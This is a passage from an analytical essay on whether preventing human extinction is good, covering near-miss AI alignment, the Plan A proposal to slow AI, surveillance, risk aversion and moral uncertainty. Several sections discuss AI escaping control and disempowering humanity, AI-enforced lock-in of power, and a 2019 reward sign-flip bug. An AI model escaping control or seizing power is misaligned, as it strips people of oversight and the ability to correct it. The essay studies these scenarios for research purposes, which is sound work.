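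They give two reasons to expect lasting damage. Survivors competing for scarce resources might race to develop dangerous technologies, such as advanced AI, without precautions. Their values might also be worse than ours. The current period of social progress is unusual in human history, and we don't understand its causes well enough to be confident it would resume after a collapse. Christiano is more optimistic and thinks a civilisation that rebuilt itself would recover most of its potential to do good.

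A catastrophe that falls short of extinction could still reduce the population for a long time. In one of the models in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, culture determines how many children people want. If half the population dies, each survivor has twice as much capital and becomes richer, but families don't get larger. The population then stays 50% below the level it would otherwise have reached. If average welfare is unaffected, then on the total view, preventing such a catastrophe is worth half as much as preventing extinction.

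The critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay agrees that a catastrophe could lead to power struggles and crueller values, but doubts that this is a good reason to focus on extinction. People who want to prevent extinction as efficiently as possible work on the threats most likely to kill everyone, which are often not the ones most likely to cause lesser catastrophes. The main example is AI alignment, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude from their estimate because misaligned AI is more likely to cause complete extinction.

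On suffering-focused views, lesser catastrophes may also have a benefit, because they slightly reduce the chance that people will ever have the technology to spread suffering through space. The critique says it is unclear whether this benefit outweighs the harm, but it tentatively favours preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation.

### Peace, pandemic defences and refuges

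Diplomacy and arms control usually leave power with many governments, which can renegotiate a treaty that works badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a more peaceful, better coordinated world would make wiser decisions generally, develop AI more safely and be more likely to avoid the worst futures, which probably involve war and arms races.

Broad work on peace probably improves coordination more than narrower projects do, but narrower projects receive less attention, so extra effort on them may reduce extinction risk more. A further argument in the critique is that anyone who mainly wants better coordination should promote it directly rather than hope for it as a by-product of preventing extinction.

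Pandemic defences have a smaller alteration effect. Forethought points out that a single government or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or subsidise ultraviolet lighting that sterilises indoor air. This gives nobody much power over anyone else, and people can switch the lights off if they turn out to be harmful. Their value therefore depends mostly on M, plus the benefit of preventing smaller pandemics.

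It is unclear how a severe pandemic would affect later institutions. One symposium participant guesses that the effect on future values would be roughly neutral on average. Liberal democracies might collapse, but frightened survivors might cooperate more to prevent another pandemic.

Some people who focus on suffering doubt that these benefits are enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Gloor's tentative view that gains in stability don't outweigh the greater chance of a vast future in which much could go wrong. Tomasik once hoped that preventing catastrophes would be good even on a purely negative utilitarian view. He later stopped supporting work on risks other than AI, partly because malicious biotechnology seemed fairly likely to kill everyone, relative to its chance of causing only chaos and conflict.

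A refuge matters only if almost everyone else dies, so it changes very little in worlds that would have survived anyway. Its value depends on what the survivors and their descendants do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they rebuild a civilisation worth 60 and a 60% chance that they die out soon afterwards. The expected value of their future, M, is then 0.4 × 60 = 24, so a one-point increase in the chance that somebody survives is worth 0.24. A one-point increase from preventing the disaster would be worth 1 if the future without the disaster is worth 100. The people who run the refuge would also choose most of the founders of the next civilisation, and a mistake in that choice would be very hard to correct.

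### When alignment nearly succeeds

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It could prevent extinction, but it would also affect every future in which people rely on advanced AI. Its effect on what the future is like if humanity survives could therefore be larger than its effect on whether humanity survives.

Who holds power after extinction is averted depends on whom the AI obeys. A perfectly obedient AI could help a small group take over a country and suppress all opposition. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) therefore lists concentration of power among a few people separately from humans losing control of AI.

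AI that is almost aligned could be much worse than AI with goals unrelated to ours. Suppose developers want an AI to fill space with happy minds. If it learns to create minds but measures their happiness wrongly, it might create trillions that suffer. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would create minds only if they helped it make paperclips.

A simple error can also reverse a goal. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model on human ratings when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The model kept writing fluent English, but it learned to produce the kind of text people had rated lowest. It could do this only because the ratings contained information about what people disliked.

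The following numbers are invented, and show how a rare near miss could cancel the benefits of alignment research.

| Outcome | Value | Chance without the research | Chance with the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned AI | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Extinction caused by an indifferent AI | 0 | 49% | 38% |
| Near miss | −1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Expected value | | 40 | 40 |

The research lowers the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, but the higher chance of a near miss cancels the gain. If the chance of a near miss stayed at 1%, the research would be worth 10. On a threshold view, a higher chance of near misses could outweigh any increase in the chance of a happy future.

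Nobody knows how alignment research affects the chance of a near miss, meaning an AI with almost correct goals. Research that takes AI from unrelated goals to almost correct ones probably raises that chance, while research that takes it from almost correct goals to correct ones lowers it. One of Trammell's readers expects that thinking about marginal surviving worlds would shift AI safety work away from methods that risk creating "almost aligned" AI.

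This worry conflicts with a Forethought recommendation to choose an AI's goals so that it would still produce a good future if it escaped control and disempowered humanity. Giving an AI some human values could make the outcome of such a takeover much better. But it could also make a near miss more likely, because an AI with the goal of creating minds can go wrong in ways that one that only makes paperclips cannot. The recommendation is therefore safer if developers look specifically for errors that would lead to suffering.

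### Slowing or banning AI

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It defends the delay as a way to prevent extinction and also, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), to reduce the danger of power being concentrated in a few countries and companies. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, *AI 2040* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo discusses loss of control and concentration of power as separate problems for the plan to solve.

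The worlds saved by a slowdown in AI development may tend to be well run, because the US and China can agree on one only if their governments are fairly competent and able to cooperate. But development could also slow down for much worse reasons. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* considers what surviving worlds would look like if building superintelligence normally led to extinction. Humanity might have survived in them because terrorists attacked data centres, or because civilisation collapsed and most knowledge was lost.

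The same essay shows that how humanity avoids extinction can determine whether moving power from AI companies to governments is good or bad. Giving governments more power may improve the future if humanity survives because they respond sensibly to early warnings, but may make it worse if humanity survives because they start a nuclear war that happens to stop AI development.

A deal could also break down. Under Plan A, governments pause improvements in AI software from about 2030, but total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal then broke down, this computing power would greatly accelerate an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% without a deal, 5% if the deal holds and 60% if it breaks down. The deal lowers the risk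 only if its chance of breaking down is below (20 − 5) / (60 − 5), or about 27%.

Governments could instead dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips, so that the stockpile doesn't grow. But then a secret project with a hundred thousand chips might give its owners a decisive advantage, whereas the same project would matter much less if legitimate developers had far more chips. A ban that prevented superintelligence also might not prevent a concentration of power, because less capable AI might be enough for mass surveillance or a military coup.

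Critics also worry about how governments would use the powers that a slowdown gives them. In an online discussion of the plan, also titled *AI 2040*, a defender accepts that the US and China could begin with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but replies that the alternatives have the same problem. The defender argues that Plan A at least spreads the most advanced AI across more companies and countries and lets the public see more of what they do. The plan includes a ban on releasing models for anyone to download, but the defender thinks it would still work without the ban.

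Plan A's long-term aim is to hand control to AIs that people are fairly sure have human interests at heart, with 2040 as a guess for when this will happen. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, notes that the plan seems carefully worded to avoid calling this decision wise. The policy analyst Séb Krier objects that the plan leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the opposite is true.

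A slower pace gives people more time to find mistakes before the handover, but if they found out afterwards that the AIs' goals were slightly wrong, they might be unable to take control back. The plan is therefore much easier to correct if people transfer power in small, reversible steps than if they give the AIs full control at once.

### Surveillance and world government

Slowing AI would leave some dangers in place. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn and never putting them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one example, he imagines that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. A few people would want to destroy a city, and police could not catch them all in time.

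Bostrom argues that civilisation would need much stronger preventive policing, global governance, or both to survive a black ball like this. At the extreme, everyone would wear a device that continuously recorded what they did, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be building a weapon. Bostrom recognises that such a system could also strengthen a tyranny. The recordings would expose dissidents as well as bomb-makers, and societies often correct their worst mistakes because dissidents point them out.

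The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government is the most dangerous way to protect humanity. Past totalitarian regimes softened or fell partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and because people could see that life was better abroad. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with, and technology that extended a dictator's life could delay the succession indefinitely. Caplan guessed there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

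To see what these guesses imply, suppose a free world is worth 100, a totalitarian one is worth nothing, and the risk of extinction is 20% without a world government and zero with one. The expected value is then about 0.8 × 100 = 80 without a world government and 0.75 × 100 = 75 with one, so a world government would be worse even if it abolished the risk of extinction.

The result reverses if a totalitarian world is worth more than about 20. It could be worth that much, because a thousand-year regime may still take up only a small part of a future lasting millions of years. If the totalitarian world is instead worth −100 because the regime causes vast suffering, a world government has an expected value of only 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people could ever get rid of such a regime.

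Advanced AI could make dictatorships much harder to end. AI systems could enforce a ruler's laws without wavering, and replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has ended many dictatorships. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill says that lock-in, where institutions or values become permanent, is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. He mentions institutions that AI enforces and rulers whom AI keeps alive indefinitely. Mogensen's gut reaction is that extinction is at least as likely, though he says he hasn't thought about it much. If MacAskill is right, an effort that slightly lowers the risk of extinction but gives one group lasting control could easily do more harm than good.

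Preventing extinction does not always require watching everyone. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most advanced AI chips are in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide because each can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The US and China could restrict chip sales to licensed customers, send inspectors, and use sales records to trace existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find 98.5% of those chips. Inspecting data centres threatens ordinary people's freedom much less than recording their daily lives, and two rival governments inspecting together can check each other. But this works only while building dangerous AI takes a very large number of advanced chips. If better software let people build it on a few ordinary computers, governments would have to watch people much more closely to prevent it.

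## Aversion to risk and ignorance about the far future

When we judge survival by its expected value, a small chance of an enormous gain can outweigh a likely loss. Many people are more cautious than that. Expected value also requires probabilities for futures thousands or millions of years away, which probably no one has.

### Giving extra weight to worse outcomes

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses the example of a birdwatcher, Sheila, to argue that people who want to do good may be cautious about risk. Sheila enjoys each new species exactly as much as the last. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected number, 50, but it seems perfectly reasonable to choose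 the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for Sheila's choice. The theory values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome, since the result will be at least that good. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In an expected value calculation, the weight is the chance itself, but a risk-averse person uses a smaller number, such as the chance squared.

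Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of paying 0, a 30% chance of paying 50 and a 50% chance of paying 100. Its expected value is 65. The chance of getting at least 50 is 80%, and the chance of getting 100 is 50%, so for someone who squares the chances the gamble is worth

0 + 0.8² × 50 + 0.5² × 50 = 32 + 12.5 = 44.5.

This gives the worst outcome a weight of 36% instead of 20%, and the best a weight of 25% instead of 50%. A higher power represents more caution. With a power of 1.5, Sheila would take a guaranteed 36 birds over the coin flip for 100.

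Suffering-focused views also give extra weight to bad things, but they do so because those things involve suffering. Buchak's theory weights an outcome by how it ranks among the possible outcomes, so someone can count happiness and suffering equally and still be averse to risk.

### Pettigrew's case for extinction

Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live extraordinarily happy lives for a billion years. In the worst, as many people suffer just as intensely for just as long. The third is a middling future, either long and mediocre or short and happy. In the fourth, humanity dies out this century. The model measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

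| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with a power of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | +100 trillion | +0.3 trillion |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction this century | 10^4 | 1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |
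| Total | | | +99.1 trillion | −1.1 trillion |

Survival clearly has the higher expected value. But raising 1 in 100,000 to the power of 1.5 gives about 1 in 32 million, so the best future counts for about 1/300 as much, while the worst counts for 1.5 times as much. Mogensen calculates that extinction is better than survival in this model for any power above about 1.38. That power is not extreme, since Sheila would still need at least 39 guaranteed birds to give up the coin flip.

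Pettigrew concludes that a moderately risk-averse person who accepts the model should support a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity over one that works to prevent extinction. With a power of 1.5 or more, this holds whatever the current probability of extinction. With a power of 1.5, it also holds if great art and science multiply the value of the happy future by up to about 2.5. The result is less stable if the charities also improve the odds of a good future relative to a bad one. Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction. Many people will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its moral premises, and Pettigrew remains agnostic.

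The result depends heavily on the happy future being very unlikely. Suppose it had a 10% chance and the miserable future a 0.1% chance, which keeps the ratio at 100 to one. With a power of 1.5, their weights would be about 3.2% and 0.15%, and survival would be far better than extinction. Pettigrew tests many changes to the model, including a wide range of extinction risks, but the happy future stays very unlikely in most of them.

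### Is extinction the safe choice?

Pettigrew's model counts only human welfare, so extinction has a guaranteed neutral outcome. Mogensen objects that extinction also has an uncertain outcome once we count wild animals and possible replacement civilisations. We know more about human values than about those of a replacement civilisation, so a cautious person could see survival as the safer option.

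Mogensen also has a less obvious reply, which works even if nothing would follow us. Suppose you can add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of adding 1 and a 50% chance of adding 4. If you square the chances, the gamble is worth 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, so you should prefer the certain 2. Now suppose the rest of the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The world with the certain gain is then worth 5.4, and the world with the gamble is worth 5.57. The gamble is now better because the total is uncertain even if you choose the certain gain.

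The same thing can happen with human survival. Mogensen supposes a 60% chance that the rest of the universe has a total welfare of zero, a 20% chance that it has 10^25 and a 20% chance that it has −10^25. If suffering fills the universe, the total will be terrible even with a happy human future, so a risk-averse person gives that happy future more weight rather than less. With these probabilities, survival is better than extinction in Pettigrew's model for whole-number powers as high as 21. Buchak suggests that a reasonable person could count the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much as the better half, but not much more than that. A factor of five corresponds to a power of only about 2.6.

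Mogensen calls the assumptions about the background very crude. The reply works only if the background is both uncertain and much larger than anything at stake here, so it would have little force if life existed only on Earth. It also requires caring about the total welfare of the universe rather than the difference humanity makes. Total welfare is the right thing to care about when ranking whole worlds, so this seems to be the best answer to Pettigrew about the value of survival.

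Aversion to risk can also arise within ordinary expected utility theory, if extra value matters less and less as the world gets better. Mogensen describes a utility curve that makes people cautious when the world as a whole is good and risk-seeking when it is bad. Someone with this curve who believed the universe contained mostly suffering might be eager to gamble on human survival.

### Whose attitude to risk?

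So far, the argument applies only to people who are themselves averse to risk. Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew finds this too strict but agrees that cautious people's attitudes should get extra weight. In Pettigrew's example, eight climbers are roped together in bad weather, and the leader can't consult them. Five would go on to the summit and three would turn back, but it seems the leader should turn back. Since most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, even someone who enjoys risk might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

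In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the climbing case differently. They say the leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why it is fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if they might be averse to risk.

They also doubt that respecting people's attitudes to risk makes outcomes better. Under one policy, Ann is certain to get a small benefit, while Bob has a 1% chance of a large benefit and otherwise gets nothing. Under a second policy, Ann has a 1% chance of the large benefit, a 98% chance of the small benefit and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob has a 2% chance of the small benefit and otherwise gets nothing. On Buchak's theory, both can prefer the first policy. But the chances can line up so that both policies give a 1% chance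 that one person gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. Someone who didn't mind which person got which benefit would then have no reason to prefer either policy.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, infers from a similar case that respect for people's attitudes to risk must be about something other than the value of outcomes. If so, this respect may affect what we are allowed to do to future people, but we can't use it to show that a world without them would be better.

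Another problem arises when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and who would grow up averse to risk. Or she could have a different child in her thirties, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Judged by the attitude to risk of whichever child she has, she should have made the other choice. Mogensen adds that we can't calculate how good a gamble is for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes, so we can't add up each person's own risk-weighted prospects for future generations.

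### Reducing the worst dangers directly

Even a very risk-averse person need not favour extinction. Pettigrew's extinction charity raises the risk of extinction from 1% to 1.001%, which cuts the chance of the long miserable future by about one part in 100,000. An effort that made permanent tyranny or mass cruelty less likely by the same proportion would reduce the chance of the worst future just as much, without making good futures less likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that this is better on any attitude to risk. Like Knutsson, they also warn that trying to hasten extinction could make a terrible future more likely.

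Risk aversion does weaken one argument for waiting, which is that our descendants could prevent disasters elsewhere. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that civilisations on Earth and one other planet will both turn out wonderful, at +100 each, or both terrible, at −100 each. The chance that they turn out wonderful is 70%. Someone who squares the chances values one such planet at −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, and so would prefer both to be empty. If humanity ended now, the other planet would remain, for a total of −2. If humanity waited before ending itself, there would be a 50% chance that it could first prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. The three possible results would then be −100 (15%), 0 (50%) and +100 (35%), and waiting would be worth

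−100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5.

So on this theory, it is better to end humanity now, even though waiting might bring about the result this person wants. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open how much this counts against the theory. It is at least a reason to be cautious about using the theory to make irreversible choices.

### A neutral best guess

All of these calculations use definite probabilities. Kruus (2025) argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may know nothing about whether the far future will be good. Experts' political and economic forecasts become little better than chance after about five years, and even population projections rarely extend much beyond a century. If we are equally ignorant about every distant future, then for each possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. The expected value of the far future is then zero, and the main remaining reason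 to prevent extinction is that it would kill everyone now alive.

Kruus works out what this does to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion on health systems to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats this century. The cost of saving one year of life is

C / (N × L × R),

where C is the total cost, N is the expected number of such extinctions per century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the share of the risk removed. If humanity would otherwise have a good future lasting a million years, L is 10^16. With N at 0.02, each year of life then costs $0.125. If only eight billion existing people count, with 50 years each, L falls to 4 × 10^11 and the cost rises 25,000-fold, to $3,125.

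Kruus gives about $32 for this case, apparently because the calculation used 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, instead of 0.01, the share removed. The right-hand column gives the corrected figure.

| Expected extinctions per century (N) | Kruus's cost per year of life | Cost with R at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $32 to $126 | $3,125 to $12,500 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $4,509 to $12,626 | $446,000 to $1.25 million |
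| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $7,891 to $394,571 | $781,000 to $39 million |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Kruus concludes that preventing extinction is less cost-effective than this on five of the six estimates, and after the correction it is less cost-effective on all six. But this result covers only one expensive programme and one set of risk estimates. The earlier guess about AI risk from a commenter on Lewis's essay implied a cost of about $3 per year of life, without counting future people.

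### Can weak evidence tip the balance?

Even if we know very little about the far future, a slight reason for optimism can give it a large expected value when the stakes are enormous. Kruus spreads probability evenly over futures that range from entirely good to entirely bad, then makes the good half slightly more likely. If the future holds 10^18 lives, a 50.01% chance that it is good on balance gives it an expected value equal to 10^14 good lives. A future with only 10^14 lives would have the same expected value only if we were certain that all of them would be good.

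Kruus finds that a 50.1% chance of a good future is enough to make the health programme cheaper than the global health charities on most of the estimates. This figure has the same error. With R at 0.01, the chance has to be about 81% for a future of 10^16 life-years, so the case for the programme requires real confidence that the future will be good. For a future of 10^20 life-years, a chance of about 50.003% is enough.

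Evidence this weak can come from a claim about motives instead of a long-range forecast. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that agents rarely want suffering for its own sake, and if they are right, utopias and dystopias are not equally likely. But someone who relies on 50.003% has to know that the true figure isn't 49.997%, and the side effects of what indifferent agents do could alone make that much difference.

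### No usable estimate

Someone with no usable estimate of the far future's value can't assign it any value, not even the zero that a neutral best guess would give. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) represents such a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. On the maximality rule, which he considers plausible, we should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value according to every probability in the set.

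Suppose the future will be worth either +100 or −100, extinction is worth zero, and the evidence supports any probability of a good future from 40% to 60%. The expected value of survival could then be anything from −20 to +20, so the rule favours neither survival nor extinction. This differs from indifference, because someone who was exactly indifferent would prefer survival if it also brought a guaranteed benefit of 1. Under the rule, that benefit would only shift the range to between −19 and +21, which still favours neither option.

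That difference matters for Kruus's comparison. If our best guess about the far future is neutral, we can compare the options by their nearer benefits alone. Without a usable estimate, we can't leave the far future out, even when assessing global health charities. Saving a child from malaria may eventually raise or lower the population, and it is unclear which would be better. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good therefore need not prefer giving to a malaria charity over giving to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. On this view, ignorance about the far future leaves extinction prevention and global health unranked, rather than ranking extinction prevention lower.

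The maximality rule is also flawed, because it can permit an option that is not the best under any of the probability assignments being considered. Suppose that three options have expected values of 10, 0 and 4 under one assignment and 0, 10 and 4 under another. The rule permits the third option because neither of the others beats it under both assignments. Mogensen thinks that rival rules have problems too.

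Many people would rather make their best guess at the probabilities and calculate from those anyway. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) reports that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may be right, but thinks the alternatives are worth exploring. Mogensen calls it naive, because a single precise probability can hide how little evidence supports it.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

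DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that we not only lack probabilities for the consequences of our acts, but have never even thought of many of those consequences. The argument assumes that to prefer one act to another for its effects on everyone, we need grounds to expect that a version of ourselves who could add up all the consequences would find it better. DiGiovanni also holds that our understanding of effects on the whole future is too coarse to give us such grounds, and concludes that a purely impartial concern for the good gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other.

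DiGiovanni rejects the natural reply that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, arguing that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly. Discovering one new consideration can also change what we should expect of the considerations we haven't discovered.

Others reply that our judgements are probably at least slightly better than chance, which should be enough to favour one side. People constantly act on such judgements in ordinary life, where they are also unaware of many things. DiGiovanni thinks ordinary judgement deserves some trust because we understand the mechanisms involved or have often succeeded in similar cases. But nobody has a track record of steering civilisations over millions of years, and people who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier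 conclusions. Their judgement could also be systematically wrong, for instance because some possibilities are more interesting to think about than others.

This is a serious challenge to anyone who relies on a very slight edge, but it doesn't show that every comparison is hopeless. We don't need to forecast the next million years to expect that people who want happiness will produce more of it than people who want misery. Whether that expectation is enough depends on how wide the range of reasonable estimates is, and DiGiovanni accepts that disagreements about this partly come down to intuitions that are hard to spell out.

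### Setting the far future aside

If considering the far future doesn't help us decide what to do, we could set it aside and act on the effects we do understand. *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) develops this idea into a theory called bracketing, which can support altruism focused on the near term. However, it is still unclear whether to set effects aside person by person or region by region, and the theory can produce circular rankings.

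If we set aside the far future, we would still have to weigh saving the people now alive against the suffering of farmed animals over the next few decades, and even that comparison does not automatically favour survival.

Ignorance about total consequences doesn't make every choice arbitrary, either. DiGiovanni points out that people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on adding up all the effects of an act. Such values would support protecting people from a plague even if no one can say what the next million years will be worth.

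## Combining the verdicts when unsure which moral view is right

Even someone who could foresee the entire future would have to decide which moral view to judge it by. The total view and a threshold view can give opposite verdicts on the same future, and every population axiology has implications that many people find hard to accept. So it is reasonable to divide one's confidence, which philosophers call credence, among several views.

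Suppose Maya has credence 0.6 in the total view, 0.2 in a person-affecting view and 0.2 in a suffering-focused view. She has settled on a forecast, from which she calculates that survival is worth +100 compared with extinction on the total view, +1 on the person-affecting view and −X on the suffering-focused view, where X is positive. What should she conclude about survival?

### Acting on the favoured view

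The simplest method is to follow the view with the highest credence. For Maya that is the total view, so she would favour survival however large X is.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, give several reasons to reject the method of following only the view one finds most plausible. Someone who has a credence of only 10% in their favourite view may choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse than another. They also have no reason to find out what the other views imply, even if those views are almost as plausible to them.

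The method also depends on how we count views. Suppose Maya notices that there are four versions of the total view, which measure animal welfare differently, and gives each a credence of 0.15. Her favourites are now the person-affecting and suffering-focused views, tied at 0.2, even though she is as confident in the total view as before.

### Expected value across views

Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People lock their bicycles even if theft is unlikely, because turning a key costs much less than losing a bicycle. Similarly, Maya can multiply each view's value for survival by her credence in that view and add up the results:

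0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × X = 60.2 − 0.2X.

This is positive until X exceeds 301. Maya gives the total view three times as much credence as the suffering-focused view, so the suffering-focused view prevails only if the stakes on that view are about three times as large. The person-affecting view hardly affects the result. A view on which survival and extinction were equally good would not affect the result at all, even if Maya were 99.9% sure of it.

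The calculation requires a common scale, because 100 units on one view and 301 on another mean nothing together unless the units match. In an example from Greaves and Ord, population A has four people with an average welfare of 50, and population B has sixteen with an average of 25. The totals are 200 and 400. Someone with equal credence in the average and total views might calculate that B is better by

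½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5.

But if we multiply all the average view's values by a million, its ranking of outcomes stays the same, yet A now comes out far ahead.

One solution is to scale two views so that they assign the same value to something they agree on. The total view and a person-affecting view can agree on the value of helping someone who is already alive. If survival would save 8 billion living people and allow 10^14 equally good future lives, then about 12,500 times as much is at stake on the total view as on the person-affecting view, rather than the 100 times in Maya's example.

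This is harder with suffering-focused views. Suppose survival would bring 150 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, so it is worth +100 on the total view. Suppose also that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness on the suffering-focused view. If the two views agree on the value of happiness, survival is worth 150 − 500 = −350 on the suffering-focused view, so X is 350 and Maya should favour extinction. If they instead agree on the badness of suffering, the suffering-focused view counts happiness a tenth as much as the total view does. Survival is then worth 15 − 50 = −35, and Maya should clearly favour survival. Both versions of the suffering-focused view rank every possible future in the same order, so no forecast could help her choose between them.

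Some philosophers think moral theories have absolute stakes, which would make these two versions different theories. With a credence of 0.1 in each, Maya would get 60.2 − 35 − 3.5 = +21.7. Others think each person has to settle on a scale, but that many scales are reasonable. Neither view determines which numbers Maya should use.

### Giving each view an equal say

Another solution is to adjust the scales so that no view has more influence merely because its numbers are larger. In Maya's choice between survival and extinction, we can set the gap between the two options to 1 on every view. The result is

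0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6,

which favours survival whatever X is. With only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence. It ignores how strongly each view favours its option, which was one of the main attractions of using expected value.

It also makes the verdict depend on which other options are available. Suppose Maya could also bring about a vast future of mild misery, worth −900 on the total view, −1 on the person-affecting view and 0 on the suffering-focused view, which we can take to be a threshold view that counts only agony. If we now set the gap between the best and worst options to 1 on each view, the gap between survival and extinction shrinks to 0.1 on the total view and 0.5 on the person-affecting view, but remains 1 on the suffering-focused view. Survival is then worth

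0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04

compared with extinction. The miserable future comes last, so Maya would never choose it, but adding it has made extinction her best option.

MacAskill, Ord and Bykvist recommend giving each view's values the same variance, a measure of spread, rather than the same gap between best and worst. With two options, both methods give the same verdict. The three would normalise over the available options, partly because this is easier in practice. Normalising over every possible option would avoid the problem with the third future, but it is hard to say what that enormous set contains.

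### Views with unlimited stakes

If X is infinite, expected value favours extinction even if Maya's credence in the suffering-focused view is one in a billion. The same happens with a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh agony, if we represent its stakes as infinite. But she might also have a tiny credence in a religious view on which human extinction would be infinitely bad. She would then have to subtract one infinity from another, which has no definite answer.

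Few people would let such small credences decide everything. The critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay is sympathetic to threshold views but accepts that these views should not automatically override others. Most consequentialists would not let a slight credence in absolute moral prohibitions settle all their decisions, and they should treat absolute priorities about suffering the same way.

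Maya could limit how much any view can have at stake. With a limit of 200, the result is 60.2 − 40 = +20.2, and with a limit of 1,000, it is 60.2 − 200 = −139.8. The verdict therefore depends on the limit she chooses. Normalising over two options avoids this choice, because the suffering-focused view never has more than its 0.2 share.

Very large finite stakes are also a problem for the total view. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill considers a choice between a happy society that stays in our solar system and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a society 20 times as large. The gamble has twice the expected value on the total view, but MacAskill finds choosing it problematic. He suggests that value might rise more slowly as the number of happy people grows, but he thinks such views also have serious problems.

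### A moral parliament

Bostrom and others have proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates, an idea discussed in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024). Maya's parliament might have 60 delegates for the total view and 20 for each of the others. If the delegates only voted, the total view would always win, so the proposal is more interesting if they can bargain.

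*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019, an earlier draft) develops the idea with the mathematics of bargaining. The standard solution, from John Nash, compares each possible deal with what the parties would get if they failed to agree, and chooses the deal that maximises the product of their gains. A party's gain can count for more if its credence is higher. Multiplying one party's numbers by a thousand multiplies that product by the same factor for every deal, so the same deal wins and the parties don't need a common scale.

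To see how a bargain might work, suppose Maya can fund only one of three efforts. The numbers are invented, and each column can have its own scale.

| Effort | Total view (0.6) | Person-affecting view (0.2) | Suffering-focused view (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A refuge for surviving a catastrophe | 10 | 1 | −10 |
| Safeguards against vast suffering | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A peace treaty | 9 | 5 | 5 |
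| Average result if a lottery decides | 8 | 1.6 | −3 |

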